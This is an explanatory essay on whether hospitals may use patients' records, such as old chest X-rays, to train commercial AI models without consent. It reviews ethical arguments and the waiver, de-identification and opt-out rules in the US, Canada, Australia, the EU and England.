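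Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend requiring patients to share their records by comparing it with taxes, jury service and compulsory vaccination. All of these rest on laws, and a hospital that decides by itself to hand over records has no such authority. Ballantyne and Schaefer recognize this and prefer legislation after public debate, partly because they regard a loss of public trust as the most serious obstacle to their plan. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think low-risk research would need little or no legal change.

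As Ploug describes her view, Greenspan thinks the state may organise people's general duty to help and collect their contributions, mainly through taxes. Demands for labour or other non-monetary help raise harder questions about autonomy. She would allow national service if it is short and people have some choice about the kind of service. The same reasoning suggests a further limit on using records without asking, since a state could ask everyone to contribute to research but let each person refuse certain uses.

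### Company profits

On the easy-rescue argument, a company's profit is not in itself an objection. The model's benefit to patients is what counts, and a commercial product may reach more hospitals than a free one that nobody maintains. Profit matters if a high price keeps the product from people who need it.

The fairness argument gives less support to commercial use, because the contribution patients owe is to a shared effort, and a company that keeps the results for itself is not sharing them. Ballantyne and Schaefer's ban on commercialising results would rule out the X-ray project as planned, so the hospitals could not rely on this argument if they let the company sell the model.

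Larson and colleagues take a middle position. They would let hospitals charge a modest fee for access, but not sell the data for profit or give one company exclusive rights. Companies could profit from the algorithms they build, because Larson and colleagues see the data as raw material and the design work as the source of the value. Other developers could get the same images and compete. Under these rules the X-ray project could go ahead if the company had no exclusive deal, and patients would have no claim to the money.

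One exception lets a hospital share data with a company that funds its research, as long as the money is for the research and not the data. This is hard to police because outsiders will struggle to tell which the company is paying for.

### Patients without access to the tool

The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín objects to the fairness argument because millions of people in the US get little or nothing from medical research. Ploug raises a similar problem about new treatments that only a few patients can afford.

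Ballantyne and Schaefer reply that almost everyone has benefited from research on clean water and vaccines, and that people must serve on juries whether or not the courts have ever helped them. They also argue that patients who receive more care generate more data, so people contribute roughly in proportion to how much they benefit. Finally, if disadvantaged groups withheld their records, health policy would fit their needs even less well.

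These replies support a general duty to contribute to research better than they support a duty to help build a particular product. Benefiting from clean water is a reason to give something back, but it doesn't explain why an uninsured patient should help train an X-ray model that only expensive clinics will buy. The number of records a patient has is also a poor measure of how much they have benefited, as the authors partly admit, since a patient may have many scans and still go without good treatment. And better data on a disadvantaged group help its members only if somebody uses the results in their care.

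Faden and colleagues have a better answer, because their framework makes inequality the responsibility of those who run the project. Under it, anyone proposing to learn from patients' records must check whether the benefits will go mainly to people who are already well off, and whether a different design could extend them to others. The hospitals in the X-ray project could meet this demand by giving the company access only if it supplies the model at an affordable price to clinics that treat uninsured patients.

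## The case for use under review, with public benefit and a right to refuse

Most research law falls between these two positions. Hospitals should normally ask patients for consent, but an independent body may excuse a project from asking if the project serves the public, the risk to patients is low and asking is not feasible. Many supporters of this view also think patients should be told about the project and be able to refuse. The hospitals in the X-ray project would then apply to an ethics committee, announce their plan and remove the images of anyone who objected, instead of writing to 70,000 people.

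The best-known version is in the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). CIOMS lets a committee waive consent if the research would not be feasible or practicable without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. The committee must first consider whether a reduced form of consent would work. For records from routine care, CIOMS also requires an informed opt-out. Patients must know about the arrangement, get enough information, be told that they can withdraw their data and have a genuine chance to object. Old records from hospitals that never offered such an opt-out, perhaps including the X-rays from 2012, need a waiver.

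CIOMS says researchers need explicit consent, not just an opt-out, if the research carries more than minimal risk, uses "controversial or high-impact techniques" or takes place where people are especially vulnerable. It gives immortal cell lines as an example of such techniques for tissue but offers no example for data, so a committee would have to decide whether a commercial AI model counts as a high-impact technique.

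### Why these conditions

Schaefer, Laurie and colleagues (2020), in *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, list four things that can justify using someone's data: the person's consent, anonymity of the data, possible benefit to that person, and the public interest. The patients in the X-ray project have not consented, the hospitals can trace the images back to them, and the model will come too late to help many of them. Only the public interest is left to justify the project. When it must justify a project alone, Schaefer and colleagues require more than the social value that all research on people should have, because otherwise every study worth doing would pass.

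The limit on risk exists for a different reason. A committee should not accept a serious danger on people's behalf, even though they may choose to accept one for the sake of others. CIOMS also counts risks to the group a patient belongs to. This partly answers Ploug's worry about studies that encourage prejudice against fat people, because a committee could refuse such a study even if every record stayed secret.

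The impracticability condition, which lets hospitals skip consent only when asking patients is impracticable, makes sense if consent is valuable for its own sake. Ballantyne and Schaefer drop the condition because they base their argument on a duty to take part in research. Anyone less sure of that duty has a reason to keep the condition.

Review has to be independent because researchers gain from a waiver. Refusing the waiver can end a study, so applicants, as Schaefer and colleagues point out, are tempted to exaggerate the study's importance and its chance of success. Sethi and Laurie (2013), in *Delivering proportionate governance in the era of eHealth*, put the burden of proof on those who invoke the public interest.

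An opt-out lets people like James refuse. CIOMS adds that as data becomes harder to fully anonymize, it becomes more important that patients can have their data removed. Because removal does little once a model is trained, the hospitals in the X-ray project would have to notify patients well before training starts, so that they have time to respond.

### What "public interest" has to mean

In a separate paper, Ballantyne and Schaefer argue for the term "public interest" over "public good" and "public benefit". Economists use "public good" for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Larson and colleagues called old X-rays a public good, but they meet only the first condition, since a hospital can easily refuse access. "Public benefit" is too narrow because it leaves out justice, including who gets the benefit.

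Schaefer and colleagues say that a study contributes to the public interest if it can be expected to substantially advance the health interests of a group that society cares about, or should. The group can be small, such as patients with a rare disease, or one whose health the majority neglects, such as the Roma in Europe. Research that benefits only a sponsor's profit margins does not meet this standard.

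That still leaves "substantially" open. Few researchers can forecast a study's effects with any rigour, and few committees could check the forecast, so Schaefer and colleagues suggest looking at features that are easier to judge:

- whether the study addresses an official health priority
- how robust its design is
- whether the researchers will publish results and data openly
- whether the findings stay free of patents
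- how directly they bear on care or policy

The X-ray project does well on the last of these, because a working product is about as direct a result as research can have. It probably does badly on openness and patents. But none of the five is decisive, and Schaefer and colleagues accept that patents can encourage valuable research. A committee using their list could therefore approve a project that Ballantyne and Schaefer's ban on commercial use would rule out, even though Schaefer co-wrote both proposals.

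Two committees could also judge the same application differently. Schaefer and colleagues want full committees, with enough lay members, to decide the early cases and publish summaries of their reasons, so that precedents build up. England's National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the confidentiality of health records, issued guidance on public benefit in December 2022 after a dialogue with the public. According to the National Data Guardian (2024), participants said they would not trust an evaluation if outsiders could not see how the result was reached.

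### How hard asking has to be

"Impracticable" is even less precise. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* (Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 42 articles and found four meanings: asking for consent demands too much of researchers, spoils the results, harms the patient or means nothing to the patient. Many articles said that asking becomes impractical when there are very many patients, but none gave a number.

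One study in the review found that ethics committees look at the number of patients, while researchers compare the effort of asking them with the resources they have. In the X-ray project, a committee may well find 70,000 people too many to ask. For researchers, the answer would depend on their budget, since $3.3 million would end a doctoral student's project but might be a modest part of what a company spends on bringing a product to market. Judging by the number of patients also has the odd result that a project becomes easier to excuse the more people it leaves unasked.

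Laurijssen and colleagues would remove consent bias from the feasibility condition. If some groups rarely respond to consent requests, the results may be less useful, but asking was still feasible. They argue that the committee should weigh that loss when it judges the study's social value. They also warn that a lenient committee may encourage researchers to plan studies in ways that make asking infeasible, for example by leaving its cost out of the budget.

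This is a good reason to treat old and new records differently. Many of the patients X-rayed in 2012 have since moved or died, but Radboud has shown that a hospital can ask new patients as they arrive. If a hospital could have done the same and chose not to, it has a much weaker claim ten years later that asking has become impracticable.

The World Medical Association (WMA), which brings together national doctors' organisations, is stricter. Under its *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016), an ethics committee may confirm a waiver of consent only to protect the population from a "clearly identified, serious and immediate threat" when anonymous data would not suffice. Training a product to read chest X-rays would hardly meet that test. However, the declaration also accepts other procedures if a democratically adopted national law authorises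 them and strict data protection rules apply. In effect, parliaments decide whether consent can be dispensed with in ordinary times. The WMA's Declaration of Helsinki, in the 2013 version that Laurijssen and colleagues quote, is more lenient. It allows research on stored data, with a committee's approval, where consent would be "impossible or impractical to obtain".

### When asking endangers privacy

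In the heart failure study *Registered nurse effect on long length of stay*, the privacy argument against seeking consent applied to staff as well as patients. The researchers would have needed identifying details of another 11,448 people just to ask them.

Some risk remains even when the hospital sends the letters itself. A letter sent to an address recorded fourteen years ago may reach a stranger or a former partner. This is unlikely to matter if the letter is about a chest X-ray, but a letter about records from a psychiatric ward could reveal something the patient has told nobody. Signed consent forms also create a new list of names that somebody has to protect. Laurijssen and colleagues count the distress a request can cause, which the Irish family doctors feared too.

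The argument has some force for sensitive records and for researchers who don't have patients' names. But it doesn't justify keeping patients uninformed, because a hospital can put up posters, publish a list of projects and run an opt-out without giving researchers any names.

### Social licence and care.data

A project can meet every legal condition and still lack the public's permission. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, use the idea of a social licence to explain how this happened to care.data, a programme to collect records from family doctors across England. The sociologist Everett Hughes wrote about the licence society grants to certain occupations. Writers on corporate responsibility later used the term for what communities expect of companies beyond obeying the law, with Australian mining as the usual example.

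The care.data programme had a firm legal basis in a 2012 act that let a national information centre collect identifiable data. Family doctors had to send their patients' data every month, except for patients who opted out. The programme had six official aims, including better care, more choice for patients and economic growth. Within weeks of the start of a public information campaign, opposition from patients and doctors was so strong that the programme was suspended for six months in February 2014.

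Carter and colleagues give three reasons why care.data ran into trouble. The first is that the people running it did too little to earn trust. They sent a leaflet to households instead of to individuals, and it could easily be mistaken for junk mail. The leaflet explained the benefits but not the risks, although the information centre acknowledged a small risk that someone could be re-identified. It contained no opt-out form and mentioned care.data only when directing readers to a website. By the standard CIOMS set a year after their paper, this was barely an informed opt-out.

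The programme also changed what patients could expect of their family doctor, whom they had trusted to keep what they said private. It was unclear who the programme was for. Many patients think of the health service as a public service, and the programme's explicit aim of economic growth made them wonder who would profit.

Carter and colleagues conclude that a social licence requires protection from exploitation, service of the public good, and reciprocity, which starts with real two-way communication. They allow commercial aims if someone can hold the users of the data to account. Reasonable citizens must be able to see both the outcome and the process behind it as defensible, even if not everyone agrees.

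No official body grants a social licence, and it is much easier to recognise that a project lacked one afterwards than beforehand. Carter and colleagues point to Scotland, where a research programme consulted the public first and then chose between consent, anonymisation and official authorisation according to each project's risks. Gaining public support also takes more than telling people how their data will be used. The National Data Guardian wants "no surprises" for patients, but concedes that people can expect a use of their data and still not accept it.

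### Terms for companies

The X-ray project would test this argument, because the hospitals might have to buy a model trained on their own patients' images. The contract would largely determine whether the project still benefits the public.

The hospitals could negotiate to get the model free or at a capped price. This helps their own patients most directly, but it helps patients elsewhere only if the cap covers other buyers too. They could refuse to grant exclusive access, as Larson and colleagues propose. Or they could take a share of the returns, as royalties or stock. That brings in money for care, but also gives them a reason to want high prices and to approve the next deal.

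The people who judge whether a project serves the public should not answer to those who gain from it. The National Data Guardian had a similar concern when NHS England took over the national data body NHS Digital in 2023, because NHS England might then both supply the data and use it. She pressed for independent oversight, and the official guidance now calls for an advisory group with an independent chair and a majority of independent members.

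The terms must also be in place early. The WMA wants contracts to settle intellectual property before anyone shares the material, and CIOMS wants institutions to state who is likely to benefit. AI adds another reason to agree on terms early, because once the company has trained its model, the hospitals can demand their images back but not what the model has learned from them, so they have little to bargain with. The WMA has been revising its declaration since April 2025, and its activity report, WMA (2026), names products built from health data as a source of new dilemmas about sharing benefits.

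### Fig leaf or obstacle

Someone who thinks hospitals must ask first may see these safeguards as a cover for using records without permission. Reviewers can read "public interest" and "impracticable" broadly enough to allow almost any project, and under Radboud's old opt-out most patients did not know there was anything to refuse. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* reports a related criticism of the US system, that experts choose both the research topics and the protections while the public has no say.

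Defenders can reply that consent forms have the same weakness, as the Düsseldorf patients who signed without asking any questions suggest. They can also strengthen the arrangement by adding more lay members, publishing reasons and notifying patients individually. But a committee may not adopt these improvements, and the objection succeeds against one that accepts a page of assurances from the applicants and publishes nothing.

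In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British body, argued that overlapping rules and nervous officials were blocking valuable studies. As Carter and colleagues recount, the academy said that health service organisations generally insisted on consent or anonymised data, although the law offered a third route through an official advisory group. The academy accused that group of demanding proof that each use was absolutely necessary instead of asking whether the intrusion was proportionate. It believed that the public would accept much more than the officials did.

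The reaction to care.data is evidence against that belief, or at least against extending it to a national programme. Carter and colleagues note that most evidence of patients' support came from people whom researchers had asked about a particular study, often on a disease they cared about. But care.data is weaker evidence for adding more review, because it already had a committee to examine requests for data and lacked a clear explanation and an easy way to refuse.

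The infection programme that Faden and colleagues describe is a harder case for defenders of review, because there the concern about oversight itself put lives at risk. The best reply is to match the scrutiny to the risk, as the Scottish programme tried to do. A hospital checking its own infection rates would then need little more than a public notice, while a company seeking 400,000 X-rays for a commercial product would need review by a full committee.

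## Waiver by an ethics committee in the United States, Canada and Australia

The United States, Canada and Australia all allow an ethics committee to waive patient consent for a project. In each country, the committee must find that seeking consent is impracticable and that patients face little risk. Australian committees must also weigh the project's benefits, and privacy law in Australia and Ontario adds a public interest test that the US waiver rules lack. Hospitals in all three countries can avoid many of these requirements by first removing names from the records, which suits AI developers because names are of little use in training a model.

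### The Common Rule in the US

The main US regulation on research ethics is the Common Rule, which many federal departments share. It covers research that any of them conducts, funds or regulates. A federal grant would bring the X-ray project under the rule. If the company paid for everything, the rule might not apply, although some hospitals follow it for all their research.

The current text is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A committee may waive consent if it finds and documents that:

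1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the patients
2. researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
3. if they want identifiable records, they could not practicably use records that identify nobody
4. the waiver will not harm the patients' rights and welfare
5. the patients will get further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate

Minimal risk means the expected harm is no more likely or severe than the harms of daily life or a routine examination. The X-ray project would probably meet this standard because the company would receive no names.

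The second condition is more open to interpretation because the rule doesn't define "practicably". A committee has to decide whether the hospitals could reasonably spend $3.3 million trying to reach 70,000 people, many of whom have moved or died. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert both got waivers, which suggests that committees accept that seeking consent is impracticable for large collections of old X-rays.

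The third condition would apply differently to the two stages of the project. Hospital staff need names or record numbers to match each X-ray with its report, but nobody needs them to train the model. A committee could therefore waive consent for the extraction and require staff to remove the names before the company receives anything.

The fourth condition is hard to apply. If patients have a right to decide who uses their records, as Ploug thinks, every waiver harms their rights and no project could meet the condition. Committees presumably interpret "rights" more narrowly, for example as rights under other laws. To meet the fifth condition, the hospitals could describe the project on their websites, but a committee may decide that even this is unnecessary.

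None of the five findings concerns the public interest. A committee must separately judge that a study's risks are reasonable given its benefits and the importance of what researchers may learn. But it does this for all the research it approves, including research with consent, so the test is weaker than the one Schaefer and colleagues propose for waivers. Under the rule, committees also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the results as research risks. They would probably have to ignore the stigma that worries Ploug, which a committee following CIOMS could consider.

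If a hospital asks a patient for broad consent and the patient refuses, no committee can waive consent for that patient's identifiable record. Patients who never answer do not have this protection. The rule discourages hospitals from asking, because a hospital that never asks can seek a waiver for every patient.

The Common Rule defines "human subjects" as living people. In *Dynamically predicting renal failure after development of diabetes across biobanks*, Jensen, Dhaubhadel and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts kidney failure from the records of 708,435 US veterans with diabetes. During the years the records cover, 136,666 of them died without kidney failure, so at least 19% of the people in the dataset are not human subjects under the rule.

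### The HIPAA waiver

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), another US law, applies no matter who pays for the research. It governs what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with records that identify patients. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, HIPAA and the Common Rule often apply to the same project.

HIPAA normally requires a patient's written authorisation before a hospital uses an identifiable record for research. An ethics committee may waive this, and so may a privacy board, a similar body that considers only privacy. The text in eCFR has three conditions:

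- the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy
- researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver
- they could not practicably do it without the identifiable records

To meet the first condition, researchers need a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, unless they have a health, research or legal reason to keep them. They must also promise in writing not to reuse the records or pass them on, with a few exceptions such as other research that HIPAA permits. The company therefore couldn't simply keep identifiable X-rays for its next product. But once the hospitals destroy the list linking codes to names, they can no longer find and remove the images of a patient who objects.

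The review can be light. The chair of a privacy board may approve a waiver alone if the risk to privacy is minimal. *Research Uses and Disclosures*, advice from the US health department (HHS), lets the boards judge whether a project meets the conditions. A hospital may also rely on a researcher's waiver documents as evidence that the project needs all the data requested.

HIPAA doesn't require a waiver for the records of patients who have died. The researcher must state that the research needs the records and concerns only dead people, and must document the deaths if the hospital asks. The X-ray project includes both living and dead patients, so the hospitals would gain little by separating them.

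The company's involvement matters most when it pays for the records. HIPAA bars hospitals from selling identifiable records unless each patient authorises the sale. It makes an exception for research if the payment is no more than the cost of preparing and sending the data. A hospital that traded identifiable X-rays for royalties or stock would probably break this rule. The rule doesn't apply to de-identified data, so hospitals that want a share of the profits have a reason to de-identify their records.

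### The FDA's rule

The X-ray model would also need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the company could sell it. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that the FDA regulates AI tools as medical devices when they analyse patient data to produce diagnostic information.

The FDA has its own consent rules for clinical investigations, which could apply if the company tested its finished model on stored X-rays and submitted the results. Until December 2023, the exceptions were for emergencies and certain military uses. The FDA then added a waiver for minimal-risk investigations. Its five conditions, listed in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, match those of the Common Rule almost word for word. A committee that had approved the training could therefore apply the same test to the evaluation.

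### Ways to avoid a waiver in the US

The Common Rule exempts some secondary research even when the original records identify patients. Researchers may use such records without consent if they write down nothing that would let anyone readily identify the patients, directly or through a code, and do not contact or re-identify them. Another exemption, which HHS calls the HIPAA exemption, applies when HIPAA already governs the use of the records as research, public health work or "health care operations".

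For researchers inside a hospital, the HIPAA exemption can remove the need for all five Common Rule findings. They may still need a HIPAA waiver, but the board then considers only privacy and whether the project needs the records. Nobody has to decide whether proceeding without consent would harm the patients' rights and welfare. The company couldn't rely on this exemption if it received identifiable records for its own research, because HIPAA generally wouldn't govern what it did with them.

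De-identification goes further, because HIPAA's limits no longer apply to the data. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* describes two methods. Under the safe harbor method, staff must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, device serial numbers, full-face photographs, exact ages over 89 and every part of a date except the year. They may keep the first three digits of a zip code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

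Removing identifiers from the X-rays is mostly routine, but removing them from the radiologists' reports is harder because a name can appear anywhere in free text. The safe harbor list covers details of patients and of their relatives, employers and household members. It does not cover hospital staff, so the staff names that the MIMIC-CXR team's program missed would not have broken the rule.

The alternative is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical training must find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and must document the analysis. The regulation does not define "very small" numerically. An expert can approve details that the checklist would remove, such as exact dates, which are useful for models like Comet that learn from the timing of events. The risk also depends on who receives the data, because a company that already holds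 other information about the same patients could identify them more easily than a university could.

With either method, the hospital may keep a list that links codes to names. It may not derive the codes from information about the patient, for example by scrambling the medical record number, or tell anyone how to reverse them. The X-ray images could therefore count as de-identified in the US even though the hospitals could trace each one to a patient.

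If the hospitals de-identified the X-rays first, HIPAA would require no authorisation, waiver or opt-out, and they could charge the company any price. The Common Rule probably wouldn't cover the company's work either, because it treats a record as identifiable only if the investigator can readily find out whose it is. The training data could even include X-rays from patients who had refused broad consent. Federal agencies must reconsider the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and assess which new techniques can identify people. They could then issue guidance that brings some of these projects back under the rule.

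A hospital that wants to keep real dates and full zip codes without hiring an expert can release a limited data set. Staff remove 16 kinds of direct identifier, and the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. HIPAA allows this for research without a waiver, but it still protects the data and limits their sale.

Hospitals may also use identifiable records for their own operations without authorisation, under eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations*. As eCFR defines them, operations include quality improvement, provided that generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. HIPAA does not require a board to approve such work. The hospitals would have a good case that training a model on their own X-rays to speed up their own reporting counts as operations, and a company could do the work as their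 contractor. But the X-ray project is meant to produce a product for other hospitals to buy, which would be hard to describe as improving care at the hospitals that supply the images.

Developers often combine a waiver with de-identification, as the MIMIC-CXR team did. Companies have more reason to rely on de-identification alone, as Lyra Health reportedly did with therapy transcripts, because they then don't need the board's approval and the limits on payment don't apply. It is hard to tell how many models hospitals build as part of their operations, since they don't have to apply to anyone or publish what they do.

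Recent AI policy has left these rules largely unchanged. According to Chambers, the use of AI does not alter HIPAA's rules on who may use records, and a proposed overhaul of its security requirements missed its target date in spring 2026. States can add stricter protections, which the Common Rule leaves in place. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but those laws remain enforceable in the meantime.

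### Canada

Canadian universities and hospitals that receive money from the three federal research agencies must follow the agencies' Tri-Council Policy Statement. Under its Article 5.5A, researchers may use identifiable information without consent if they satisfy the ethics committee that:

1. identifiable information is essential to the research
2. using it without consent is unlikely to harm the welfare of the people it concerns
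3. they will protect those people's privacy and keep the information safe
4. they will respect any known preferences people have expressed about its use
5. asking for consent is impossible or impracticable
6. they have any other permission they need

The policy defines "impracticable" as a degree of hardship that jeopardises the research, and mere inconvenience does not count. A company that expects large sales would therefore have to explain why it couldn't pay $3.3 million. It could still argue that many of the patients have died or can't be found.

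The fourth condition protects more people than the US rule on refused broad consent. A patient who had written to the hospital objecting to research would be excluded from the X-ray project, even if nobody had asked them to sign a consent form.

*Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation* (Shah, Abel and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that would need such a waiver. The researchers want to test whether language models can extract facts from the charts of injured workers at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto. They would start with 50 charts from 2018 to 2024 and use 25 of them to further train two medical models.

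The team accepts that the workers' consent to treatment was not consent to research. It argues that contacting them is impracticable because many finished their programmes years ago and are no longer in touch with the hospital. This argument is weak for 50 people, because at the $48 a person that Cote and colleagues paid, contacting all of them would cost about $2,400, or a third of the project's original grant of $7,305. For the full set of about 1,738 records, which the team hopes to use later, the cost would be about $83,000, and hardship would be much easier to show.

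The team could make a better case from how many workers would likely reply. If 42% signed, as in Cote and colleagues' study, 21 charts would remain, fewer than the plan requires for training alone. But Laurijssen and colleagues would not accept this as proof that asking was infeasible.

The safeguards are stronger. Hospital staff would replace names with codes before any text went to rented cloud computers, which would process it without storing it. They would destroy the list of codes after the charts were annotated, and the research dataset after five years. Shah and colleagues also worry that extraction errors could affect workers' compensation. If a hospital or insurer adopted the system, those errors would mostly hurt future claimants, but Article 5.5A concerns the people whose records the researchers use.

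By August 2026 the team had not applied to the two ethics committees. It expects to apply in late 2026 and will drop the study if they refuse the waiver. In the grounds it gives, the team does not mention objections that workers may already have made, so the committees would need to ask about them.

Provincial law comes in through the sixth condition. Under Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act, a researcher who wants identifiable records without consent needs a written research plan, an ethics committee's approval and an agreement with the hospital. The committee must consider whether:

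- the research could reasonably succeed without the identifiable information
- the safeguards are adequate
- obtaining consent would be impractical
- the public interest in the research justifies the loss of privacy

Neither Article 5.5A nor the Ontario test rules out commercial research. But unlike a US committee applying the five findings, an Ontario committee that weighs the public interest has a reason to ask the X-ray company about its prices and its plans to publish. The public interest in the project would be smaller if the price kept the model out of most hospitals.

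De-identifying the X-rays first would remove the need for consent under the Tri-Council policy, but a committee would generally still have to review the project if the hospitals' own researchers took part. The committee would have to check that the company couldn't access the list linking codes to names. Ontario also prohibits most attempts to identify people from de-identified health information.

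### Australia

Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research has the longest list of conditions. Before waiving consent, a committee must be satisfied that:

- the research carries no more than low risk
- its benefits justify any risk of harm from not asking
- asking is impracticable, for example because of the number, age or accessibility of the records
- there is no known or likely reason to think the patients would have refused
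- the project protects their privacy sufficiently
- the researchers have an adequate plan to keep the data confidential
- where practicable, they have a plan to share results that matter for the patients' welfare
- commercial use will not deprive patients of money to which they are entitled
- no law prohibits the waiver

The X-ray project would easily meet the impracticability condition, because the National Statement lists the number and age of records as possible reasons. The condition about likely refusals is harder to meet. *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, an article by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, cites a survey in which 83% of Australians said companies should need people's approval before training AI on their personal data. This shows that people want to be asked, but not that most would refuse. A committee could reasonably want evidence about this use, since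 many patients view commercial research differently.

The plan to share results gives the hospitals a reason to keep their list of codes, because somebody would need a way to contact the patient if the model found a missed tumour on an old X-ray. The condition about money has limited effect, because patients are seldom legally entitled to a share of what a company earns from their records.

Private health providers must also comply with the Australian federal Privacy Act. The act allows them to use health information without consent for research relevant to public health or public safety, if seeking consent is impracticable and they follow guidelines approved under section 95A. Under those guidelines, an ethics committee must find that the public interest in the research substantially outweighs the public interest in protecting privacy. Separate guidelines under section 95 cover information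 from federal agencies, and public hospitals mostly come under state or territory rules.

This is the most demanding public interest test in the three countries. A private radiology chain would have to show that the X-ray model served public health and was more than a good investment. It could strengthen its case with evidence that the model finds urgent cases sooner and a commitment to supply it to public hospitals at a reasonable price.

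If the chain de-identified the images first, it could avoid the Privacy Act's test. In 2025 the privacy regulator found that I-MED, Australia's biggest radiology chain, had not broken the act when it gave patients' scans to an AI company, because the de-identified scans were no longer personal information. But the regulator told CHOICE that this depended on strict controls, and that the same data might not count as de-identified if someone released them publicly. The X-ray hospitals would therefore need a contract that limited what the company could do with the images. Under the National Statement, they might also exempt the project from ethics review if it was low-risk and used only data that identified nobody. Their list of codes would make that harder to argue.

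The regulator says the Privacy Act requires consent only in limited circumstances, even for identifiable information, but it advises companies that train AI on people's data to tell them. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, wants to exempt some businesses from obtaining consent if they commit to acting in people's best interests. Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, opposes weakening the rules and argues that Australia can both protect privacy and raise productivity.

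## Permits, exemptions and opt-outs in Europe, the United Kingdom and East Asia

The European Union leaves its member states to make most decisions about using health records without consent. From 2029 an EU law, the European Health Data Space, will let researchers and companies apply to a public body for a permit, and patients will be able to opt out. England has kept most of the EU's data protection law since Brexit but also has an older duty of confidentiality, and a project has to satisfy both. Japan and South Korea rely mainly on opt-out notices and coded data.

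### Research under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers data about identifiable living people, regardless of who funds the research. Under the GDPR, a hospital needs two separate justifications to use health records for research.

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the general grounds for using personal data. Consent is one of them, but a public hospital can instead rely on a task in the public interest, and a company on its "legitimate interests" if the patients' interests do not outweigh them. Article 9 also prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another, in Article 9(2)(j), covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law, as long as that law is proportionate and contains specific safeguards for patients.

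Article 89 requires researchers to use no more data than they need, and not to use data that identify people if other data would do. Pseudonymisation is the usual safeguard. Patients can object to research for reasons specific to their situation, unless the research is necessary for a public interest task, and national law can restrict this right further. The GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research, so the company in the X-ray project could use the exception too.

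The exception depends on national law, so the same project can be lawful in one country and unlawful in its neighbour. Ireland normally requires explicit consent, but a national committee can waive that requirement. Since 2024 Germany has let hospitals use their own treatment records for research without patients' consent, but they generally may not pass those records on. German hospitals could therefore train the X-ray model themselves more easily than they could give the images to the company. France has its own authorisation procedures.

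The GDPR also requires an organisation to tell people how it uses their data. Article 14(5)(b) lifts this duty if the organisation got the data from somebody else and telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and it mentions research in particular. The organisation must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing the information. This exception would help the company but not the hospitals. They took the X-rays from the patients themselves, so Article 13 applies, and it has no such exception. The hospitals would have to rely on what they told patients at the time or give notice now.

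### A Dutch example

Kuipers, Overmars and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in documented clinical features of memory clinic patients*, used a language-processing program to find complaints such as headaches and forgetfulness in 1,036 letters about 915 patients who visited a memory clinic in Utrecht between 2011 and 2023. They labelled 200 of the letters by hand to extend the program's vocabulary. They found no difference between men and women that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

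The letters came from a hospital database that replaces names with codes and lets patients opt out of research. A medical ethics committee decided that the study fell outside the Dutch act on medical research involving people and did not need formal approval. Kuipers and colleagues say they did not ask for consent because contacting everyone would have taken disproportionate effort, and they cite Article 14(5)(b).

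That article removes a duty to inform patients but does not provide the exception that Article 9 requires. The better authority is the Dutch act that implements the GDPR. The act allows research without explicit consent if the research serves a public interest, asking for consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and safeguards protect patients' privacy. Dutch law on medical treatment also requires that the patient has not objected. The study may well have met these conditions, so the wrong citation does not mean it was unlawful.

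People could disagree about whether asking 915 patients for consent takes disproportionate effort. At the rate Cote and colleagues paid, it would have cost about $44,000. A stronger reason for not asking is that some of the patients will have had dementia and others will have died since 2011. The study also had tighter limits than MIMIC-CXR, because Kuipers and colleagues cannot share the letters with other researchers and their hospital did not let them use large language models on the text.

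### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is meant to replace this patchwork with one procedure. It entered into force in March 2025. According to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*, it covers patients' access to their own records as well as secondary use for research, innovation and policymaking. An application for secondary use will go through five steps:

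1. Hospitals and other data holders describe their datasets for a public catalogue.
2. A researcher or company applies to a health data access body, which each member state must name by March 2027.
3. The body checks the purpose, the safeguards and whether the applicant needs the data, normally within three months.
4. If it grants a permit, it collects the records from the holders and anonymises or pseudonymises them.
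5. The applicant analyses them in a secure data environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data.

Applicants get anonymous data unless they show that it would not serve their purpose. In that case they get pseudonymised data, but never the list that links codes to names. *European Health Data Space (EHDS)* adds that they are not allowed to try to identify anyone.

The EU law, published in full on EUR-Lex, requires data holders to supply 17 categories of data, from hospital records and insurance claims to genetic data and readings from wellness apps. Only individual researchers and very small firms are exempt, unless national law includes them. Other companies must share their health data even if the data contain trade secrets, but the access body must refuse an application if it cannot otherwise prevent a serious risk to those secrets.

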